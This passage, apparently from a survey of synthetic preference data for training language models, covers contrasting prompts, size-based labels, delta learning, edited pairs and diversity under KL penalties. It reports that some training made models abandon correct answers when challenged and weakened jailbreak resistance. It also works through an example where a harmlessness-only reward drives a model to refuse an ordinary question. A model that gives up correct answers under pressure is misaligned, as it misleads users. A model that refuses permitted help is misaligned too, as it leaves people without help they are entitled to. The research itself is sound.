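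RE-PO is a poorer match because w equals η when the model favors neither response in a pair. With η at 0.9, the method then treats the label as 90% reliable, but a prompt label on a close pair may be only 52% reliable. PLC-DPO's tie category looks more suitable. Cho and colleagues tested a similar case by replacing up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, which made their labels meaningless. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points, and at 30% it won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO, compared with 51.6% for RE-PO. DLMA also suits close pairs, since pairs that look alike under both prompts tend to get a score near zero and so a small margin.

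All of these methods fail when most labels are wrong for a recognisable kind of pair, such as pairs in which a chat model refuses the negative prompt. Training on these labels teaches the model to disfavour refusals, so a method that relies on the model's own assessments will rate the wrong labels as more and more reliable. To find these errors, people need to compare the labels with judgements that don't depend on the prompts, made by a person or a capable judge, and check refusals, lists and other common kinds of response separately.

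## Labelling pairs by which model wrote them

A developer can also give the same prompt to two models of different strength and label the stronger model's response as preferred, again without anyone comparing the responses. Since the models usually differ in size, this can be called a size label. It avoids the problem of chat models refusing a negative prompt, because a small model gives worse answers without being asked to.

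Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, used an early version of this idea to train a model called ALMoST. They ranked responses from five versions of LLaMA, from a 30-billion-parameter model with three carefully written example conversations down to a 7-billion-parameter model with one ordinary example. Size and prompt varied together, but the prompt mattered more. The smallest model with the careful examples beat a reference model in 52 of 160 comparisons, while the largest with five ordinary examples beat it in only 39. A reward model trained on the filtered pairs agreed with human helpfulness labels 65.2% of the time, but only 55.5% without a filter for length and stock phrases.

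### The delta learning hypothesis

Kim and colleagues still wanted the preferred responses to be good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether this was necessary. They hypothesised that a model can learn from the gap in quality between two responses, the delta, to write better responses than either, even if imitating the preferred one would make the model worse.

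They first removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model at least about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either by fine-tuning on the preferred responses or by running DPO on the pairs. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
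|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Imitating the preferred responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

A gain of 0.6 points for the larger model is small, but imitating the same preferred responses cost it 7.8 points.

DPO might have helped for some reason unrelated to the labels, so Geng and colleagues ran a control. They paired the 8-billion-parameter model's responses to 50,000 prompts with the 3-billion-parameter model's responses. Training the larger model to prefer its own responses raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. Both runs used the same text, so the direction of the labels probably explains the difference, although some of it could be due to chance at this size.

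### Matching a much more expensive recipe

The larger test used Tülu 3, an openly documented set of models and training data from the Allen Institute for AI. Its preference data came from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o scored the responses at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and its fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter starting model. They replaced the responses with those of two small models from one family and used size labels in place of GPT-4o's scores. These are the averages on 11 benchmarks:

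| Preference data | Preferred model's own score | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best pair of small models matched the original data, although the model that wrote the preferred responses was no better than the model being trained. About a third of the 6.2-point gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares chat responses. But the score on a mathematics benchmark also rose, from 31.2 to 42.6, so the model had learned more than how to write responses that a judge prefers.

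GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the size labels for this pair. Under the earlier noise model, that implies a gap Δ of about 1.2, wider than the gaps implied for RLCD's original prompts. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o did not improve the resulting model, which averaged 62.9. Correcting the labels seems to have had very little benefit at this level of noise.

Geng and colleagues then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, with GPT-4o rating the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the gap in ratings, then levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55. Improving the quality of the preferred response mattered mainly until it matched the level of the model being trained.

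Two pairings made the model worse, both with preferred responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from either the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues suggest that both responses were much better than what the model in training could write, so DPO was teaching it to avoid good behaviour. In these runs, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell, which DPO allows as long as the gap between them widens.

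### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. They represent the correct rule, the student and the two teachers as directions in a high-dimensional space. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one.

For each input, training moves the student towards the better teacher's answer and away from the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two movements cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

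v = θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c is the better teacher's direction and θ_r the worse teacher's, both scaled to length 1. The better teacher lies closer to the correct direction, so v always has a component pointing the right way, however bad both teachers are. The rest of v consists of the teachers' errors. These do harm if they line up with the student's own errors, but in a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles to each other.

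In Geng and colleagues' example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student, but only very slightly. If all the errors are exactly at right angles, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. With further training it falls towards 57%, lower than either teacher's, because the student ends up pointing along v. The proof shows why weak pairs can help and why training has to stop in time, but it doesn't explain a gain as large as the one on Tülu 3.

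### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI adopted the method for its next major release. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) paired responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters. Training the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to imitate the larger model's responses lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

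Qwen3 32B scored 83.2 on the same benchmarks, so the preferred responses here came from a stronger model, but imitating them still did harm. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these responses were worse than the examples the model being trained had already learned from. As the logistic-regression argument would suggest, more training did not always help. Scores on two of the three benchmarks they plotted stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

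For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a reasoning stage, Ettinger and colleagues also tried labels from a judge model. They updated the method behind their previous model's data, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models writing the responses, but the new data was no better than the old. They concluded that nearly all the models were now so good that the preferred and rejected responses hardly differed. They therefore made sure that every prompt had some responses from weak models, and always used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one.

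| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Previous model's judge-labelled pairs | 55.5 |
| Updated judge and models | 55.4 |
| Updated, with weak models included | 56.3 |
| Updated, with weak models and the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Size-labelled and judge-labelled pairs together | 60.4 |

A better judge could not make up for responses that were too similar, the weakness of RLAIF that RLCD set out to fix. Size labels alone did about as well as the improved judge pipeline, and combining the two did best. However, about two thirds of the combination's lead over size labels came from a single set of reasoning tasks.

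Labelling by model size also favours longer responses, because larger models tend to write more. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the preferred response was longer by at least 564 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat data.

Some models need adjustments to train well on the pairs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using Olmo 3's reasoning pairs on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. DPO at first lowered the model's accuracy. The developers fixed this by switching off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the subnetworks.

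### Does the gap matter most, or the preferred response?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict delta learning. Pan, Cai and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 model as Geng and colleagues, collected five responses to each prompt, and ranked them with a reward model. Choosing better preferred responses, while holding the gap between preferred and rejected responses about constant, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap by choosing worse rejected responses, while keeping the preferred responses the same, raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

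Their theory starts from the model that minimises the DPO loss. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from distributions P_c and P_r, the trained model's probability for a response y is proportional to

π₀(y) × [P_c(y) / P_r(y)]^(1/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. The logarithm of the ratio has the same form as the ideal score for prompt labels, log P₊ − log P₋. Pan and colleagues point out that if the rejected responses come from the starting model and β is 1, the formula reduces to P_c. The trained model then simply imitates the preferred responses and can't surpass them.

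The same formula supports delta learning when the rejected responses are chosen differently. Suppose β is 1, the starting model is right 80% of the time, and the preferred responses are right 70% of the time. The trained model will be right 86% of the time if the rejected responses are right 60% of the time, but only 70% of the time if they come from the starting model itself. Whether the preferred responses limit the trained model's accuracy therefore depends on the rejected responses they are paired with.

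An experiment by Pan and colleagues fits the second case. They kept the preferred responses fixed and sampled the rejected ones from the model during training. Training the model with DPO gave a score of 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 35.8 from training it to imitate the preferred responses.

In both papers, some quality gap is also necessary, but widening it eventually stops helping. Pan and colleagues' smaller gaps may already have been wide enough, but this can't be checked directly because the papers rate quality on different scales. The Qwen2.5 pairings that made the model worse are the clearest evidence that excellent preferred responses are not enough.

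The two groups still disagree about how much it helps to use preferred responses that are better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues found little benefit from improving the responses further, while Pan and colleagues found steady gains. Part of the difference comes from the benchmarks. Pan and colleagues' headline figures are for AlpacaEval 2. On their tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, better preferred responses added only 0.7 to 3.1 points, though this was still more than they gained by widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses. Some of their weaker preferred responses may also have been worse than the model's own, and both groups would expect quality to matter there.

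The evidence suggests that developers should first make sure that the gap between preferred and rejected responses is wide enough and that the preferred responses are about as good as the model's own. After that, improving the preferred responses is safer than making the rejected ones worse, particularly for a chat model.

### Differences that nobody chose

Contrasting prompts specify an aspect to vary, though they sometimes change others by accident, whereas two models differ in many ways and the developer controls only which models to use. When Geng and colleagues read pairs from their best data set, they found no single quality that consistently separated the responses. Sometimes the larger model was correct and the smaller one wrong, sometimes it gave more detail, and sometimes it showed its reasoning where the smaller model gave only an answer.

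This breadth probably helps on a varied set of benchmarks, but the larger model isn't better at everything. Qwen2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B version. After training on responses from those two models, the Tülu 3 model's average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, but only to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suggest that the score fell because the preferred responses came from the model that was weaker on this aspect.

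Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a similar problem in Olmo 3. They asked models factual questions, challenged the correct answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter model switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it. Training on the size-labelled pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and training on the same pairs with the labels reversed gave 0.6%. The judge-labelled pairs, which came from many models, had less than half the effect of the full data set.

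Qwen3 32B gives in to such challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of each pair's ratio explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. This is roughly what the DPO formula predicts, since DPO rewards whatever the preferred model does more often than the rejected one.

Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found none in which a model gave up a correct answer under pressure. When exactly one response in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that response was usually the rejected one. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs made little difference, because the signal was spread thinly across the whole data set.

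Blank and colleagues recommend choosing models that are about equally prone to giving in, or having a judge choose among responses from many models. Matching the models works only for habits the developer has thought to measure. With contrasting prompts, one model writes both responses, so its habits appear in both and mostly cancel out, unless one prompt brings out a habit that the other doesn't.

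## Whether one-aspect prompts narrow the training data

Contrasting prompts let a developer choose how the two responses in a pair should differ, but this control may narrow the training data. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) accepts that RLCD reduces labelling errors, but objects that its prompts usually target a single aspect, such as helpfulness, which restricts the variety of the responses. For example, such pairs might teach a reward model to recognise evasive answers but include none that are friendly, thorough and wrong.

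Only one of Yang and colleagues' data sets, the helpfulness data with its single pair of phrases, targets one aspect. The 16 pairs for harmlessness also mention honesty, prejudice, legality and suitability for children, and the three for story outlines each target a different aspect. Even a prompt that names one aspect leaves the model many ways to fall short of it, since an unhelpful reply can be wrong, rude, vague or off topic. Finding out whether such prompts narrow the data therefore requires measuring it.

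### Editing one response to make a pair

Shen and colleagues' alternative, also called RMBoost, makes the second response by editing the first:

1. The language model writes one response to a prompt in the ordinary way.
2. The developer fixes the label before the second response exists, by deciding whether it should be better or worse than the first.
3. The model receives the first response and a guideline that defines several aspects. It selects a few of them and writes a second response that is better or worse on those.
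4. The pair gets the label chosen in step 2.
5. As an optional check, a judge compares the two responses, and the developer discards the pair if the judge disagrees with the label.

For summaries of Reddit posts, the guideline names coherence, accuracy and coverage. Suppose, in an invented example, that a user's roommate lost her job, the user has paid her share of the rent for two months and can't afford a third, and the user wonders whether to ask her to leave. The first summary might be:

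"My roommate lost her job and I've paid her rent for two months. I can't afford a third. Should I ask her to leave?"

The model then has to make this worse, and selects coverage and accuracy:

"My roommate quit her job. Should I ask her to leave?"

The second summary is as coherent as the first, but it leaves out the rent, which was the reason for the question, and changes losing a job to quitting one. Because the model started from the first summary, the two share most of their phrasing, whereas two summaries written separately would also differ in wording and order. Editing still leaves some unwanted differences. Cutting coverage makes a summary shorter, so pairs like this one teach the reward model to favour length.

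The model selects the aspects, so the developer doesn't control how often each one comes up. If omitting facts is easier for the model than falsifying them, most pairs will differ in coverage. On UltraFeedback, where the guideline names five aspects, Shen and colleagues found that their data raised ratings for honesty by 1.67 points, but ratings for stating confidence as a percentage by only 0.12. Uneven use of the aspects could explain this, although some aspects may be harder to learn.

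### The weighting argument

Shen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer editing, based on how far synthetic pairs depart from real ones. A real pair here means two ordinary responses with a human label. Training on synthetic pairs is equivalent, on average, to training on real pairs after multiplying each pair's loss by

β = P_synthetic / P_real

where the two probabilities are those of the same prompt, responses and label in each kind of data. If some kind of pair makes up 10% of the real data and 20% of the synthetic data, its β is 2 and it counts double. If β is 1 for every pair, synthetic data gives the same training objective as real data.

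The table shows β for each method. P is a response's ordinary probability, and P₊ and P₋ are its probabilities under the two contrasting prompts. P*(l) is the probability that people would give these two responses the label l, J(l) is the probability that the judge would, and P(l) is how often the developer uses that label.

| Method | β |
|---|---|
| RLAIF | J(l) / P*(l) |
| RLCD | [P(l) / P*(l)] × [P₊(a) / P(a)] × [P₋(b) / P(b)] |
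| RMBoost | [P(l) / P*(l)] × [P(b, given a, l and the guideline) / P(b)] |

In RLAIF, the model writes both responses in the ordinary way, so their probabilities cancel and only the labels matter. Suppose that 99% of people would prefer response a, and that the judge reverses the correct label a quarter of the time. The judge then prefers b in 25.5% of cases and people do in 1%, so β for that label is the ratio of the two, 25.5. Shen and colleagues conclude that wrong labels make β extremely large and leave RLAIF with a very biased objective. But this large weight applies to a label that is rare in real data, and multiplying the label's 1% frequency by 25.5 gives the 25.5% of cases in which the judge picks b. For RLAIF, β reflects the judge's error rate, and a reward model can tolerate many errors if they are scattered.

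For RLCD and RMBoost, Shen and colleagues drop the label term. They reason that a developer can add a copy of each pair with the responses in the opposite order and the label changed to match, so that both labels occur equally often. They therefore treat P(l) and P*(l) as uniform and cancel them. The added copies do make P(l) uniform, but P*(l) depends on what the two responses say, and swapping their order doesn't change which one people prefer.

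If 95% of people agree with the constructed label, the label term is 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.53. If only 5% agree, it is 10. The term is the same for every pair only if people agree equally with every constructed label, as they would if all the labels were certain to be right. Cancelling the term therefore leaves labeling errors out of the analysis of RLCD and RMBoost, although the argument counts the same kind of error against RLAIF.

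Shen and colleagues' filter suggests that these errors are not negligible. The judge disagreed with about 25% of RMBoost's labels, but with less than 5% of RLCD's. Some of those disagreements will be the judge's mistakes, and skipping the filter lowered the reward model's accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Still, the figures are no evidence that editing produces cleaner labels than contrasting prompts. Shen and colleagues suggest that RLCD's labels passed more often because it changes only one aspect at a time, but the prompts in their version of RLCD name every aspect in the guideline. A more likely explanation is that an edited response stays close to the original, so the judge has fewer differences to base its decision on.

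With the label term gone, RLCD has two ratios left and RMBoost has one, but the number of ratios doesn't determine which method stays closer to real data. RMBoost's ratio can be very large because a model that can see the first response tends to copy from it. Suppose an edit keeps 20 words, each of which would ordinarily have a probability of 0.5 but has a probability of 0.95 with the first response in view. Those words alone multiply β by 1.9²⁰, or about 376,000. In Shen and colleagues' measurements with the small Google model Gemini-Nano-1, the median β was closer to 1 for RMBoost than for RLCD.

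### What the reward models gained

To compare the methods, Shen and colleagues generated pairs with PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, and trained four small reward models on them. The table shows how often Gemini-Nano-1 picked the right response from a test pair after training on real pairs alone or on a mixture. The question-answering data consists of questions to be answered from Wikipedia passages.

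| Training data | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 63.67% | 79.69% | 74.61% |
| Real and RLAIF | 61.33% | 76.17% | 73.83% |
| Real and RLCD | 64.06% | 88.67% | 76.56% |
| Real and RMBoost | 67.97% | 90.23% | 77.34% |
| Real and RMBoost, no aspects named | 63.67% | 88.28% | 75.78% |

RMBoost leads RLCD by 3.9 points on question answering and by much less on the other two tasks. Most of the scores are exact multiples of 1/256, which suggests that Shen and colleagues used 256 pairs for each test. If so, the three leads amount to ten, four and two pairs, and each accuracy has a standard error of two to three points.

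The overall pattern is more convincing than any single result. RMBoost beat RLCD in 18 of 24 comparisons, tied in two and lost four, across four reward models, three data sets, and training with or without real pairs. Three of the losses came when Gemini-Nano-2 was trained on synthetic pairs alone, and RLCD led by less than a point on each data set. The fourth was with PaLM 2-XXS on summaries, also without real pairs. Both ties were with PaLM 2-XXS on UltraFeedback.

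RMBoost also uses about 30% more tokens than RLCD, because the model has to read the first response and tends to write a longer second one. A developer on a fixed budget could use those extra tokens to generate more RLCD pairs. Editing also needs a capable model. When GPT-3.5 generated the pairs, adding them to the real question-answering data lowered Gemini-Nano-1's accuracy slightly, to 63.28%, while pairs from GPT-4 raised it to 66.02%.

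For the last row of the table, Shen and colleagues replaced the aspect definitions with a general request for a good or bad response. Accuracy on question answering fell to exactly the level achieved with real pairs alone. Specific instructions evidently help, but this experiment doesn't test the criticism of RLCD, since a request for a "bad response" names no aspect.

The comparison with RLCD doesn't test whether one-aspect prompts narrow the training data either. For question answering, the RMBoost paper's positive RLCD prompt asks for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and the negative one asks for a response that fails on at least one of these. Both methods named the same aspects, so the choice of aspects can't explain RMBoost's advantage.

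The closeness of edited pairs is a plausible candidate. Lin and colleagues had found that reward models gained from harder pairs, and Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, found something similar for DPO. They scored each pair by

(σ(r_a − r_b) − 0.5) / (edit distance + |log π₀(a) − log π₀(b)| + 1)

where r is the score from a reward model and π₀ the starting model. A high value means that the preferred response is clearly better even though the two are alike in wording and probability. A data set's average score had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the difference in reward alone. Editing is a natural way to make such pairs, whether the edit changes one aspect or several.

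A direct test would compare two data sets that differ only in whether responses were edited on one aspect or several. Shen and colleagues report no such test.

A pair that differs in one aspect may even be easier to learn from. If the worse summary both omits a sentence and misstates facts, a reward model can choose the better summary from the omission alone and never learn to check the facts. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) targets one quality in each edit but varies the quality from pair to pair. A strong model lists the qualities that matter for the question, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them.

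The method, called Crome, also attaches existing pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the reward model learns not to reward differences such as length for their own sake. Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, and on its safety questions by up to 13.2%. Srivastava and colleagues changed several things at once, so these gains don't prove that single-aspect edits are better than mixed ones, but they show that a developer can change one aspect per pair and still cover many aspects in the data set. RLCD does this more simply, by drawing at random from 16 phrase pairs.

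### Weights and word counts as evidence of variety

Shen and colleagues infer that RMBoost's responses are more diverse than RLCD's because the β values for RMBoost cover a wider range. This conflicts with their use of β as a measure of mismatch, where values far from 1 are a bad sign. The inference also fails in simple cases. If real data contains ten kinds of response in equal shares, a synthetic data set with the same kinds in the same shares has a β of 1 for every kind, so the range is zero. A data set with only three of those kinds, in shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, has far less variety, but its β values for them are 8, 1.5 and 0.5, a much wider range.

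The appendices to *RMBoost* contain no direct measure of diversity, such as a count of distinct words. Yang and colleagues did count them in RLCD's training pairs, and the table shows the Dist-2 scores.

| Task | RLCD phrase pairs | RLAIF, LLaMA-7B | RLCD, LLaMA-7B | RLAIF, LLaMA-30B | RLCD, LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 16 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 69.3 | 72.9 |
| Helpfulness | 1 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 72.2 | 75.7 |
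| Story outlines | 3 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 72.5 | 70.8 |

The helpfulness row is the most relevant to whether one-aspect prompts narrow the training data. RLCD's responses there were about as varied in wording as RLAIF's with the smaller model and more varied with the larger one, so contrasting prompts didn't make the training data repetitive.

This measure could miss a subtler narrowing. Each score is based on 10,000 words from a data set, with at most 20 from each response, so it covers at least 500 responses, mostly to different conversations. Their wording will differ however the prompt describes helpfulness. Cutting each response to 20 words also removes the later part of a long answer, where an omission or a false claim might appear.

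RLAIF may also be a low standard, because ordinary sampling can produce little variety of content. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from each of 21 models and had a judge classify the values expressed in each response. On average, only 15% of the sets contained any response that leaned towards traditional values, such as religious belief, and 30% contained one that emphasised economic and physical security. More random sampling didn't reliably help, so variety in wording was again a poor guide to variety in content.

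When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", the two figures rose to 60% and 53%. Four training methods, including DPO, struggled to learn preferences for particular values from ordinary samples, even those from 21 models, because the labels could not make up for responses that were missing from the data. All four did substantially better when trained on the more varied sets from a single model.

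These differences are in values rather than quality, but the same approach would work for testing the criticism that RLCD limits diversity. A developer would list the kinds of response that matter and count how often each appears in the data. Zhang and colleagues' results also show that prompting can increase a data set's diversity as well as reduce it.

### Counting the kinds of fault

Neither β nor Dist-n measures what is wrong with the rejected responses. A thousand rejected replies to medical questions could all insult the user in different words and get a high Dist-n score, but a reward model trained on them would learn nothing about dangerous doses. If one-aspect prompts narrow the data, they most likely do so by reducing the range of flaws in the rejected responses.

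Several recent measures of variety don't address this question either. *Anyprefer* (2025) describes a test that turns 500 examples from each data set into vectors and compares their spread in the widest direction with their spread in the narrowest. A low ratio shows only that the spread is even, though it is meant to indicate diversity. A tight cluster of nearly identical examples can also have a low ratio.

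In *SpecAlign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out to produce rejected responses with varied faults. They take rules from a published specification of how a model should behave, sample 8 to 13 at a time from different subject areas, and have models provoke one another into breaking them. Each violation becomes a rejected response. They measure how the rules in the resulting data are spread across the stages of answering, how much the prompts repeat wording, and how similar the two responses in a pair are. None of these measures shows how often the rejected responses break each rule.

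Work on reasoning comes closer because it sorts wrong answers by type of error. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) used a model to label these errors. According to its labels, ordinary wrong answers mostly contained flawed logic or false premises, while those generated to look plausible mostly applied an incorrect fact or theorem within an otherwise coherent argument. The way a developer produces rejected responses can therefore change which faults they contain, as the criticism of RLCD assumes.

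More kinds of fault may not always be better. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports 9 main types and 22 subtypes of error in wrong solutions, and attributes better performance on unfamiliar tasks to this variety, although its models learned directly from the solutions, not from preference pairs. However, *SeaPO* (2025) reports that rewriting responses to contain chosen types of error, such as false facts or faulty logic, worked better than inserting errors at random. Including the faults that are relevant to the task may matter more than including as many kinds as possible.

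Huang and Goyal have the most useful method for preference pairs about general chat. They had GPT-4o-mini read 200 pairs from each of several data sets and name the three most prominent differences in each pair. They also listed 11 relevant features, including helpfulness and truthfulness, and 21 irrelevant ones, including tone and sarcasm. Only 36% to 43% of the differences were relevant and favoured the preferred response.

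They then compared a trained model's responses with its starting model's in the same way. In the case they examined most closely, the mix of differences resembled the mix in the training pairs, and the differences common in the data were also the ones the model picked up most. So an aspect that rarely differs between the two responses in a pair will probably have little influence on the trained model.

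Such an analysis depends on the list of features. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) offers a list based on people's choices. GPT-4o proposed reasons for 18,319 human comparisons, and the researchers reduced those reasons to 21 general preferences. A developer could check how many of the 21 a data set covers. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) instead uses a model's internal features, which respond to particular kinds of text. Its method gives each feature +1 if it is active above a threshold only in the preferred response, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores over groups of related features. If many groups have scores far from zero, the pairs differ in many ways, including some that nobody listed beforehand.

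Huang and Goyal's data sets were sampled in the ordinary way, without contrasting prompts, and labeled by a reward model or according to which model wrote each response. Yang and colleagues have published their preference pairs, so the same analysis could be run on their helpfulness data. If most of the rejected responses were evasive or too short, and few contained false claims, Shen and colleagues would be right that one-aspect prompts narrow the data, even though the wording is varied.

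## How optimising one aspect narrows a model's responses

A model trained on varied data can still learn to keep giving the same reply. Preference training makes high-scoring responses more likely, and if the scores cover only one aspect, the same response may score best whatever the user asked. For example, if the only aspect is harmlessness, "I can't help with that" can score well on any question. Such a reply gains more probability the further its score exceeds the others and the weaker the KL penalty is.

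### The best model under a KL penalty

Without a penalty, the objective is to maximise average reward, which a model does by putting all its probability on the top-scoring response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) separates this problem from faulty rewards and poor exploration, because the best model would give only the top-scoring response even if the reward were perfect and every possible response were sampled equally often. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that if several responses tie for the top score, putting all the probability on one of them earns the same average reward as spreading it among them.

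The KL penalty changes what counts as best. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability for response y, π(y) the trained model's probability, r(y) the score and β the penalty's strength. Training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The score r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), so the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

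The terms π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, makes them a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximises the objective.

Dividing the formula for one response, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

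π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If the two scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of the two responses' probabilities doesn't change. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) makes this point about correct solutions to a problem, which all earn the same reward. A correct solution that starts three times as likely as another should still be three times as likely after training. At the optimum, any narrowing therefore comes from differences in reward.

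This result depends on the penalty, which developers don't always use. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, studied a simplified case with several equally good responses and one bad one. They proved that without a penalty, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms end up giving only one of the good responses. Once one good response happens to become more likely, the model samples it more often, and training reinforces it again. When they added the penalty to one of the algorithms, the good responses kept their original proportions. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also reports that diversity kept falling without a penalty, and that adding one preserved some diversity but lowered accuracy on the training problems. Without a penalty, a model's responses can therefore narrow by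 chance, even if the rewards favour no good response over another.

### A refusal and three answers

Suppose a user asks how to stop a neighbour playing loud music at night, and the model can only refuse to help or suggest a friendly talk (answer A), a complaint to the landlord (B) or a call to the police (C). The reward model scores only harmlessness, and the refusal scores highest because it can't make the dispute worse. The scores and starting probabilities are invented. The table shows the best model's probabilities at three penalty strengths.

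| Response | Harmlessness score | Before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.0 | 5% | 17% | 40% | 86% |
| A: friendly talk | 0.8 | 40% | 49% | 43% | 13% |
| B: landlord | 0.7 | 35% | 26% | 14% | 1.5% |
| C: police | 0.6 | 20% | 9% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Effective number of responses | – | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The last row is the exponential of the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly the probability is spread. It would be 4 if all four responses were equally likely and 1 if the model always gave the same one.

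At first, answer A is eight times as likely as the refusal. The refusal's score is 0.2 higher, so with β at 0.05 its odds relative to A grow by a factor of e^(0.2/0.05), or about 55, making it nearly seven times as likely as A. The probabilities of the three answers also diverge, with A going from twice as likely as C to about 109 times as likely.

At β = 0.2, the effective number is slightly higher than before training, because the refusal was rare and its probability is now closer to those of the other responses. Most of the loss in variety comes as β falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Doubling every score would have the same effect as halving β, since the formula uses only the ratio of score to β. A developer who keeps the same penalty but switches to a reward model with more widely spread scores may therefore get much less varied responses.

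The penalty for leaving the starting model is too small to prevent this. Moving all the probability to one response adds a penalty of only β times the logarithm of 1 over its starting probability. For the refusal, that is 0.05 × log 20, or 0.15. The average harmlessness score would rise from 0.735 to 1, a gain of 0.265, so even complete collapse would score higher on this objective than no training.

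Now suppose the reward is the average of harmlessness and helpfulness, and the refusal scores 0 for helpfulness while A, B and C score 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The combined scores are 0.5 for the refusal and 0.8 for each answer. With β still at 0.05, the refusal almost disappears and the three answers keep their original proportions, which gives an effective number of 2.9. Real scores will rarely balance so neatly, but a second aspect can offset the advantage of a response that leads on the first.

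Adding a second aspect helps keep responses varied only if a different response does well on it. If the second aspect were politeness, an apologetic refusal might score highest on both. A single aspect may be enough to keep responses varied across prompts if the best response depends on the question. Advice about a noisy neighbour doesn't help someone who wants to make a pizza, so no single response can be the most helpful for every question. Training on helpfulness alone could still make the answers to each question less varied, but it should do less to make answers to different questions alike.

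### Harmlessness narrowed one RLCD model, helpfulness did not

Yang and colleagues measured the variety of both the training pairs and their trained models' responses. The table gives Dist-2, the percentage of distinct two-word sequences in 10,000 words of responses.

| Task | Model writing the pairs | Untrained LLaMA-7B | RLAIF | Context distillation | RLCD |
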